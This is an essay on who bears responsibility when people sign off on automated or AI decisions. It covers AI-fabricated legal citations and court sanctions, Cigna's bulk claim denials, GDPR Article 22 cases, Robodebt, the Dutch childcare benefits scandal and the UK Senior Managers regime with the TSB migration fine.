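After the Mata case became public, the programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

By then the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin was keeping a public database of such cases. It covers decisions in cases where AI produced made-up content, typically fake citations, and leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court has dealt with. An April 2026 copy lists 1,352 cases. According to Vaquill AI, the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

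Most American entries, 885 of them, involve people without a lawyer. By Vaquill AI's count, entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the first half of 2026 produced more American cases of all kinds than all of 2025.

So the database shows no sign that sanctions have reduced the errors, but it can't show that they have failed either. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) confirms that incidents grew strongly up to December 2025, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI over the same period. If that number grew even faster, the average AI-assisted filing may now be more accurate than in 2023. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, so they probably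 catch more of them.

The lawyer in Flycatcher is better evidence of the limits of deterrence than the totals are. He kept filing false citations after the judge had warned him personally, so the $5,000 penalty in Mata was never likely to stop him. He is an extreme case, though, and the lawyers whom Mata did scare into checking their work don't appear in any database.

Most penalties are also fairly mild. In Vaquill AI's count, only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and where there is a dollar figure, the median is $3,000. Legal Reader warns that inconsistent penalties may encourage people to take the risk. Some recent penalties are much harsher. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, though it said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when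 they asked to correct the filing.

Some courts have responded by requiring another certification. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered an AI certification rule but decided against it. A second certificate seems to do no more than remind lawyers of Rule 11. Requiring a copy of every case might do more, since it's difficult to attach a case that doesn't exist, although the lawyers in Mata submitted copies of fabricated cases.

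### Why the lawyers have less excuse

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by typing its name into a legal database, which takes a minute or two. Checking all 60 cases in the Flycatcher brief this way would have taken perhaps an hour or two. Making sure that a real case supports the argument takes longer because somebody has to read it, but that was part of the job long before AI. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20 per cent were false quotations.

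The lawyers therefore seem to meet both conditions for blame. They could have stopped the error, and they knew, or should have known, that it was likely. Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, assumes that every lawyer has heard the stories about fake cases. Using a product made for lawyers isn't much of an excuse either, since a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The companies that sell these tools may share the blame if they exaggerate the tools' reliability, but lawyers still have to read what they cite.

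People who represent themselves deserve more sympathy. They sign under the same rule, often without legal training or a subscription to a good legal database, and some may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision. A penalty that is fair to Schwartz in 2026 might be unfair to a tenant fighting an eviction.

Cigna's doctors are harder to judge. Like Petra Lind with her batch of refusals, a medical director could not tell which denials were wrong. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. What happened to doctors who slowed down to read the files isn't public, but doing so would have undone the saving that the list was meant to produce.

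However, she knew she hadn't looked at van Terheyden's case. The letter said his test was medically unnecessary, and her signature implied that a doctor had considered the question. That was misleading even when the denial was correct. As a licensed physician, she also had more freedom to object or find other work than a benefits clerk or a subpostmaster usually has. So she deserves some blame for signing.

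Most of the blame for the wrongful denials belongs to the Cigna officials above the doctors who signed them. In their presentation on the nerve test, officials acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". A former executive who helped conceive the system said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey area, and that the legal department approved it. There is no responsibility gap here, since several people knew a good deal about the system and could have chosen differently.

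The doctors are only partly in a moral crumple zone. They were exposed first, when ProPublica named three who had together signed more than 260,000 denials in two months. But ProPublica also explained the system behind the signatures, and the patients sued the company.

Bad sign-offs are also more dangerous when nobody has both the motive and the skill to check them. Opposing lawyers have both, and they found the errors in the Mata and Sullivan & Cromwell filings. A patient who is denied coverage may be ill, has no access to the list, and will often just pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

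### When does a person's involvement count?

The question about Cigna's button also arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them seriously, as the refusal of a loan or the loss of a job would. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. Regulators have therefore long held that the human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

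In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman might get no explanation, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in accountability, and the court dealt with it by moving the duty to explain to the company that knew how the score was produced. So a loan officer's involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

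Dutch courts and regulators have dealt more directly with people who approve automated decisions without real review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that, for some drivers, their involvement was little more than symbolic.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had failed to tell the drivers so. The case began with 171 drivers in France. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in such decisions and that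 drivers can challenge them.

Hennis, a consultant, suggests checking whether a reviewer can reach a different result and sometimes does, whether she can see why the system flagged this person, and whether she has the time and standing to disagree. PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would fail at least the checks on reasons and time. Counting how often reviewers overrule the system is useful but ambiguous, because even careful reviewers will rarely overrule a very accurate one. An organisation could learn more by giving a sample of cases to a second person who can't see the machine's recommendation, then comparing the two reviewers' decisions.

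Article 22 places the duty on the organisation that makes the decision, whoever wrote the software, while Rule 11 places it first on the person who signs. If an Uber employee had spent one second approving each account closure, Uber would still have been responsible for the breach. Article 22's approach seems better where the employer controls the workload, as Cigna did. Rule 11 suits lawyers because they usually have more control over their own workload.

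The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general ban on solely automated decisions, which it defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make many such decisions, provided that they inform the person and let her comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information, such as health data. The change reduces the temptation to add a token reviewer, because organisations can more often admit that a machine decided. But people now have to ask for a human after the decision and, judging by the figures on insurance appeals, few of them will.

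In a September 2026 report on AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the power to act on that view. The committee's recommendations are not law.

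Its standard is demanding, since a reviewer normally sees the machine's recommendation before she has formed an opinion, and automation bias can affect her even if she has plenty of time. Crick also cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that many of them rely on people for checks that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. If he is right, an agency could give Lind an hour for each claim and full authority to refuse, satisfy the legal test, and still send out many of the machine's mistakes under her name.

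## Ministers who answered for Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system

The disputes over Cigna and Uber were about whether a person had really reviewed a decision. That hardly matters under an older rule in governments on the British model. Almost everything a department does counts as the act of its minister, who has to answer for it in Parliament even if she has never heard of it. Dutch ministers answer to their parliament in much the same way. On paper, then, someone is always answerable for what such a government does. Two governments tested this in the 2010s, when an Australian and a Dutch agency used software to help demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

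### When an official's decision is the minister's

The rule comes from a wartime dispute over a food factory. The British government requisitioned it under a power that in practice belonged to a minister, but a civil servant made the decision and the minister never considered it. The owner, Carltona Ltd, argued that this made the order invalid, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 1943. Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, so officials must exercise most of their powers, and an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. A minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer to Parliament for that choice.

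If Petra Lind worked for a British government department, she would sign the refusal of housing benefit and the minister would answer for it. A 1954 scandal over farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset made it clearer what answering involves. The Air Ministry had bought the land compulsorily before the Second World War for bombing practice. After the war, officials at the Ministry of Agriculture refused to let the former owner's family buy back its share. A public inquiry severely criticised the officials, and the minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned.

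In the Commons debate that followed, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said a minister must defend an official who carried out his orders or properly followed his policy. If an official makes a mistake on a minor matter, the minister should admit it and put it right. He need not defend an official who did something reprehensible without the minister's knowledge, but he still has to tell Parliament what happened.

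Answering for a decision can therefore mean defending it or merely giving an account of it. Maxwell Fyfe required an account in every case, but he did not require the minister to be at fault, or to resign. (People often remember Dugdale as the minister who fell on his sword for his officials. Historians have since argued that he had approved the policy himself and that MPs in his own party pushed him out.)

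### A letter nobody had read

Lord Greene's rule settles whose decision it is once an official has made one. It helps less when nobody has made a decision, which was the problem in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter from it in a Deputy Commissioner's name. In the letter, the tax office appeared to agree to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a sum "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

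Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself, and he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much interest.

The judges sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority accepted Pintarich's reading of the letter, but they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They conceded that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

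The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the court should ask whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the result would look like a decision to outsiders. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, he could hardly have disowned it. Kerr added that the usual idea of a decision as the product of a human mind may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions.

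Kerr's argument is stronger than the majority's. Under the majority's test, an office that doesn't read its letters can go back on them more easily than one that does. The test could also mean, oddly, that Lind makes no decision when she rubber-stamps a refusal. That might help the claimant, because there would be no valid refusal, or it might leave him with nothing to appeal against. The majority did say that their account of a decision might not suit every legal question.

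Legislators can avoid the difficulty by declaring that a computer's output counts as a decision of the agency. Kerr cites a law on business names that does so, and Australia's social security law has a similar clause. Such clauses extend the Carltona rule from officials to machines. A claimant then knows whose decision he is challenging, but that doesn't mean anyone has thought about his case.

### A debt made by dividing by 26

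Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report pay to the tax office in totals covering a year or part of one. Under a scheme Australians called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used these totals to look for people it had overpaid. It did this from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment*. Its system spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. If the averaged figure was higher, the department invited the person to explain. If they did not reply, or could not show that they had reported their income correctly, it sent them a debt notice.

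Suppose a café employs a waiter for the whole Australian tax year, which starts in July, but gives him no shifts until January. For the first thirteen fortnights, he claims A$500 a fortnight in unemployment benefit and truthfully reports that he has earned nothing. For the other thirteen, he earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit.

The café reports that it paid him A$26,000. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and counts him as earning A$1,000 in each one, including those when he said he was earning nothing. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, he loses 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, so an income of A$1,000 would have cut his benefit by A$450. The department asks him to repay that amount for thirteen fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although he owes nothing. According to Community Legal Centres Queensland (2020), the law also allowed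 a 10 per cent penalty if a debt arose because someone had failed to provide information about earnings, which would add A$585.

The system did have some rules to allow for people's circumstances. It often averaged earnings over the employment dates the employer had given, according to the extract from the official inquiry on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). If the café had written "January to June", the waiter would have been safe. But many people have irregular earnings within a single job. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry notes in The Conversation that students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging was least accurate for claimants who had taken part-time and casual work, which governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage.

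Compliance officers already used averaging before Robodebt, but they usually tried to contact the person first and looked for records from employers and other third parties. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes a long-standing practice of averaging "as a last resort", when a thorough search had turned up too little. Robodebt averaged without that search. Two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly believed that this made no difference in principle. But an officer who phoned the café would have learned in a few minutes that the waiter had no shifts before January. Under Robodebt, he had to prove this himself, and the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

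Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, propose a "Golden Rule" for such systems, under which a computer may approve a claim but a human must review any decision that goes against the claimant. An officer would then again have had to review the waiter's debt before it was imposed, though whether that would have helped depends on what the officer could see and do.

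### Who signed for the scheme

No official signed the waiter's debt as Lind signs a refusal. The important sign-offs came earlier, when ministers approved the scheme.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a short paper on the idea from Human Services. It recorded the view of his own department, Social Services, that the plan would require a change in the law. He authorised the two departments to develop it further. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had told officials at Social Services that the revised plan would not use averaging, and had deleted the reference to it. The committee approved the plan.

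At the end of 2016, critics were questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, after Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman's office. The scheme ran for more than two more years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with the law.

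The government then cancelled the debts and began paying people back. By October 2020 it planned to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people, about A$1,900 each, according to Community Legal Centres Queensland. The government had also set aside almost 50,000 more debts on which nobody had paid anything. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a class action.

A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In her 2023 report she accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme was illegal (The Daily Aus, *‘Crude and cruel’*). She also found that Morrison had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to make sure that the cabinet understood the proposal and that it was lawful. She reasoned that he knew his department had said the law must change, so he should have asked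 why it now said the opposite. But she accepted his point that the department ought to have warned him (The New Daily, 2023).

Stuart Robert, the minister in charge of Human Services' successor in 2019, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts while privately doubting it. He told the inquiry that a cabinet minister had to support the government's decisions. Holmes wrote in her report that cabinet solidarity does not oblige a minister to say things he has good reason to think are untrue. In Maxwell Fyfe's terms, Robert kept defending the scheme when he should have been giving an account of it.

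### What the anti-corruption commission decided

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). The commission's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. After a reconsideration, a deputy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2025 and published her findings in March 2026.

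She found that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading other officials. Both have retired. The Commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because a criminal court cannot legally hear the key admissions they made during its investigation, and the rest of the evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

Its reasons for clearing Morrison show how much a minister's approval can depend on the work of officials. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget. Before the budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. They treated the final proposal as a guarantee from the department heads that all problems had been found and explained. Morrison isn't a lawyer, and early disagreements between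 departments often went away as a proposal developed.

The two inquiries also disagree about what Morrison would have learned by asking. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services had given up averaging, which ought to have puzzled him because he knew the plan was based on it. The Commission thought the head of his department would have asked Wilson, and she would have asked her staff, who had by then persuaded themselves that averaging was lawful. Morrison would then have received a reassuring answer and could hardly be blamed for accepting it.

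The Commission may be right about that one question, but Morrison had more options than a doctor clearing denials at Cigna. In this respect he was closer to the director of Lind's agency than to Lind. He could have asked for an independent legal opinion and held the proposal back until he had it, with little risk to his job. The Commission says competent independent advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

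Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the report as clearing him of misleading the cabinet. The report does clear him of this, and it goes beyond the question of corruption by finding that he had no reason to realise the proposal was misleading. But it also says he may still have been responsible to the cabinet for his department's failings, since ministers answer for their departments whether or not they are personally at fault.

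Few critics accepted this distinction. According to The Point (2026), the Greens complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free". In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had already found that two former heads of Human Services breached the public service's code of conduct 25 times between them, but both had left and faced no penalty. Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in Parliament in June 2020 for any hurt the scheme had caused, but no minister resigned over it.

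### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch cabinet did resign, over a scheme in which officials looked at individual files.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards what parents were entitled to. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a self-learning model, trained on past cases to find which features tend to go with errors. Caseworkers reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

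Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and reported that caseworkers received no explanation of why it had flagged a family. A caseworker could ask for contracts, bank statements and receipts, but she didn't know what to look for. If she found nothing wrong, she could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or she had missed something. Few parents can produce every document for a year of childcare, so the longer she looked, the more likely she was to find something missing.

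The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, even if the gap was small, might have to repay the benefit for the whole year, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. In the best-known case, about 300 families in Eindhoven lost their payments this way, without the use of an algorithm. Still, the flags show a weakness in Sheehy and Ng's rule. A human reviewed the suspicious cases, but a reviewer who doesn't know the grounds for suspicion and has to apply a law that allows no leniency can't protect anyone.

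In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it. In December 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned, shortly after parents had received copies of their files with many pages blacked out. A year later a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself.

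The whole Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that when an entire system had failed, ministers could only take responsibility together. But an election was already due in two months, and he stayed on as caretaker. His party won the most seats, the same four parties formed another coalition, and his new cabinet took office in January 2022. He remained prime minister until July 2024.

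### What resignation achieved

Defenders of ministerial responsibility reasonably argue that it exists to make sure at least one elected person answers for each thing the government does. On that view, Rutte's resignation was more than theatre, even though he lost very little by it. The doctrine has never been a way of finding out who was at fault, which takes witnesses, documents and a fair hearing. The Australian inquiries took years to do that, while a cabinet can accept responsibility in an afternoon. Voters decide whether its members should govern again, and Dutch voters had the committee's report for three months before they chose.

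The doctrine can also protect people in Lind's position. The public never learned the names of most Dutch caseworkers, because ministers stood in front of them. In Tempe, by contrast, the driver faced the cameras while her employer stayed out of court. If ministers reliably took the first blame, fewer junior officials would end up in a moral crumple zone. (Albania's prime minister offers something similar when he undertakes to answer for an AI minister.)

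This defence supports resignation better as a way of accepting responsibility than as a way of explaining what happened. Maxwell Fyfe held that a minister should at least tell Parliament the facts. A minister who resigns stops answering questions, and his successor can truthfully say that she was not in the post at the time. In the Netherlands, most of the explanation came before the cabinet fell, from a committee that questioned officials and ministers under oath. In Australia, it came from a Royal Commission that the government's opponents set up after winning an election.

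Ministerial responsibility also weakens with time, because it belongs to whoever holds the office. Morrison left the social services ministry in September 2015, before the department sent out most of the debts. Eight years passed between the cabinet committee's approval and Holmes's findings, and by then several ministers had held the post. The Dutch parents waited almost as long after the model came into use. The resignation brought attention to the problem, but the government had already promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and parents were still waiting for their cases to be settled years later. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that it could happen again. Later that year Palmen, whose memo the tax authority had ignored, became the junior minister in charge of putting things right.

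A minister can also give an accurate account only if officials tell her the truth. The Carltona rule made Withnell's work legally Morrison's, but it gave Morrison no way of knowing what Withnell had deleted. Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this. If a department has legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, it should attach that advice to the proposal and state whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. By February 2026 the government had told the anti-corruption commission that both recommendations were in force. A minister in Morrison's position would now find the advice in the file, but would also have fifty other proposals to read.

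## Named senior managers in British banks

Since 2016, British banks have had to put in writing which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business, and regulators can punish a manager who does not take reasonable steps to keep that part in order. This is more specific than the British doctrine that a minister answers for everything her department does, which offers little guidance on which checks she should make beforehand. The bank rules are probably the closest existing law to a scheme of named signatories. In 2026, MPs, regulators and the finance industry argued about whether the rules are adequate for AI.

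### What a senior manager takes on

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime was introduced when the financial crisis had left confidence in regulators low, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). It first covered banks, and later insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA oversees the safety and soundness of banks, and the FCA oversees how firms treat their customers.

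A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as running its operations or managing its risks. It also writes a *Statement of Responsibilities* for each of these managers, which says what that person is in charge of.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager if her bank broke a rule in her area and she had not taken the steps they could reasonably expect of her to prevent it. They can also act if she broke their conduct rules, which require her, among other things, to take reasonable steps to make sure her part of the business is under control and complies with regulation. Either way, they have to look at what she did, because a failure in her area is not enough by itself.

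A 2013 law would have required a senior manager whose area broke the rules to prove that she had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this harsher rule in 2016, before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that she did not take reasonable steps. Lee Castleton, who had far less power over Horizon than a bank executive has over her department, had to prove that his losses were not real.

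Regulators can fine a manager, censure her publicly, suspend her or ban her from the industry. Senior managers also commit a criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if their bank fails because of a grossly unreasonable decision they made knowing it could cause the failure.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The case that best shows how this works is an ordinary computer migration at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computers. In 2015 Sabadell, a Spanish bank, made a takeover bid for TSB and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build and run the new platform, using 85 subcontractors with whom TSB had no direct contracts.

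Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, became TSB's chief information officer that October. His Statement of Responsibilities put him in charge of the bank's information technology and of designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), its published decision against Abarca, lists several early warnings. TSB had moved a few services ahead of the rest, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 a report that Abarca helped write found that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had sometimes been too slow. The same month, the board received a warning that TSB still didn't understand the risks it was taking on through SABIS and its subcontractors. TSB had planned to switch systems that November, and Abarca played a large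 part in the decision to postpone.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to him about its readiness. A few tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed that they were ready, and it expected to hear from the fourth. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system. Most of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tests or tasks.

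Each of TSB's top executives then had to attest in writing that their part of the bank was ready. Their statements were identical, except that Abarca, in a statement dated 17 April, added a paragraph declaring SABIS prepared and reporting its assurance that it would have met its obligations in time. The paragraph ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received the attestations the next day in a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. SABIS's letter was in an online data room, but not in the board's papers.

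TSB switched over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

The PRA criticised Abarca for relying too heavily on a letter that was partly a statement of good intentions. It did not argue that he should have found the faults in the system himself. He knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter, but he never asked for an updated version, even after the tests finished on 17 April. He also did not check whether SABIS had looked critically at what its subcontractors told it, or make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot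 outsource their responsibilities", and concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000. It reduced this to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay, because he settled early. The PRA found no dishonesty or recklessness. A few months earlier, according to the Bank of England, the two regulators had fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

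Abarca was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have learned more by asking and had already helped to delay the migration once. The regulators also punished the bank before they punished him. But other people could have asked for more too. TSB's risk department and internal auditors had the job of challenging the plan, outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the project, and the board accepted one paragraph as proof that its main supplier was ready. Naming one person for each risk may lead colleagues to stop looking at it.

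Australia's anti-corruption commission cleared Scott Morrison over Robodebt partly because he had relied on officials' assurances, whereas the PRA treated Abarca's reliance on an assurance as the breach. The cases are not fully comparable, because Abarca was an expert with one enormous project and the commission was looking for corruption rather than carelessness. But the PRA's job was also easier because a rule already required Abarca to take reasonable steps, and documents set out what those steps had to cover.

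### Supervising a model nobody can read

Both regulators have told MPs that firms do not need a new senior manager for AI. The chief operating officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for the firm's overall risks. Addleshaw Goddard thinks other managers are responsible too, so the head of insurance claims could not avoid responsibility for a faulty claims model by blaming the IT department.

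Some managers doubt that they can do this. The House of Commons Treasury Committee heard that AI tools can be so complex and opaque that senior managers struggle to assess the risk to consumers, according to its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that getting expert advice on a model or investigating it in detail may not be realistic when the supplier keeps its workings secret.

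The committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. It also wanted stress tests to show how firms would cope with market shocks caused by AI.

Much of the industry preferred the existing rules. Linklaters, another law firm, argues that firms would have to treat any AI guidelines as rules, which would complicate regulation. TheCityUK, a lobby group, reports in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some of its members wanted the FCA to publish worked examples, while others wanted it to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, Jessica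 Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules".

The FCA's board had meanwhile commissioned the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. One of its questions was what reasonable steps a manager can take when a model changes every week. The TSB case shows why this is difficult, because the evidence Abarca relied on was only twelve days old and already too old. A manager who approves a model in March may be responsible for a rather different one by June, possibly without knowing that the supplier has changed it, so no single sign-off could be enough, however careful.

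### The guidance of October 2026

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. It met the committee's deadline but contains no new requirements. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it has 20 short case studies and the FCA will update it as the technology changes.

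Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains the FCA's response to the complaint about opaque models: senior managers needn't be experts in all the technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area. This is reasonable up to a point. Nobody expected Abarca to read SABIS's code, and he could have done his job by asking for evidence that the system worked. A manager can ask for the same kind of evidence about a neural network. She can have staff check a sample of its decisions, compare error rates between groups of customers, and watch for changes over time. If a supplier won't allow even these checks, she has a good reason not to buy the model.

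The FCA also recommends that firms consider negotiating a contractual right to be told about changes to a supplier's model. This partly answers the question raised in the Mills Review, because a manager who knows that a model has changed can have it tested again. But she would need staff who can repeat the tests quickly, and a large supplier, such as a leading AI company, may not agree to wait while they do.

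Some firms started using AI tools before deciding how to govern them. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, staff had no clear way to raise risks or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. That is a good reason to name the responsible manager at the design stage, as the FCA recommends, when she can still change or reject the system.

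*Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports the FCA's warnings that human review of AI decisions can become a box-ticking exercise and give firms a false sense of comfort. If reviewers have to keep stepping in to prevent bad outcomes, the FCA thinks the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had already suggested in May that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

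They are right about reviewers in Petra Lind's position, but a senior manager still needs somebody to open individual files, because otherwise she may never learn which decisions were wrong. A customer whose claim a machine has wrongly refused also needs a person to look at it again, and an executive with thousands of customers can't do that herself.

### Blame for supervision

The main strength of the British design is that a named manager can be at fault for supervising a system badly, but not simply because the system produced a wrong output. She doesn't have to predict each decision, which avoids much of Matthias's problem with learning machines. She is also better protected than if she had to sign every decision, because she has a defence if she supervised the system carefully.

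Addleshaw Goddard considers a hard case in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in its pilot, though advisers have warned her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. Customers now get a decision in two days instead of a month. For 95 per cent of them the outcome is the same as before, but the tool fails badly for the other 5 per cent, causing serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that she isn't personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable under the current rules.

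Her defence may be weaker than the example suggests. If the tool had also failed in 5 per cent of pilot cases, checking 100 decisions would have given a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. So either the pilot cases were unlike the later ones, or nobody compared the tool's decisions with the right answers. A regulator should ask about both possibilities, how soon after launch she noticed the failures, and what she did then.

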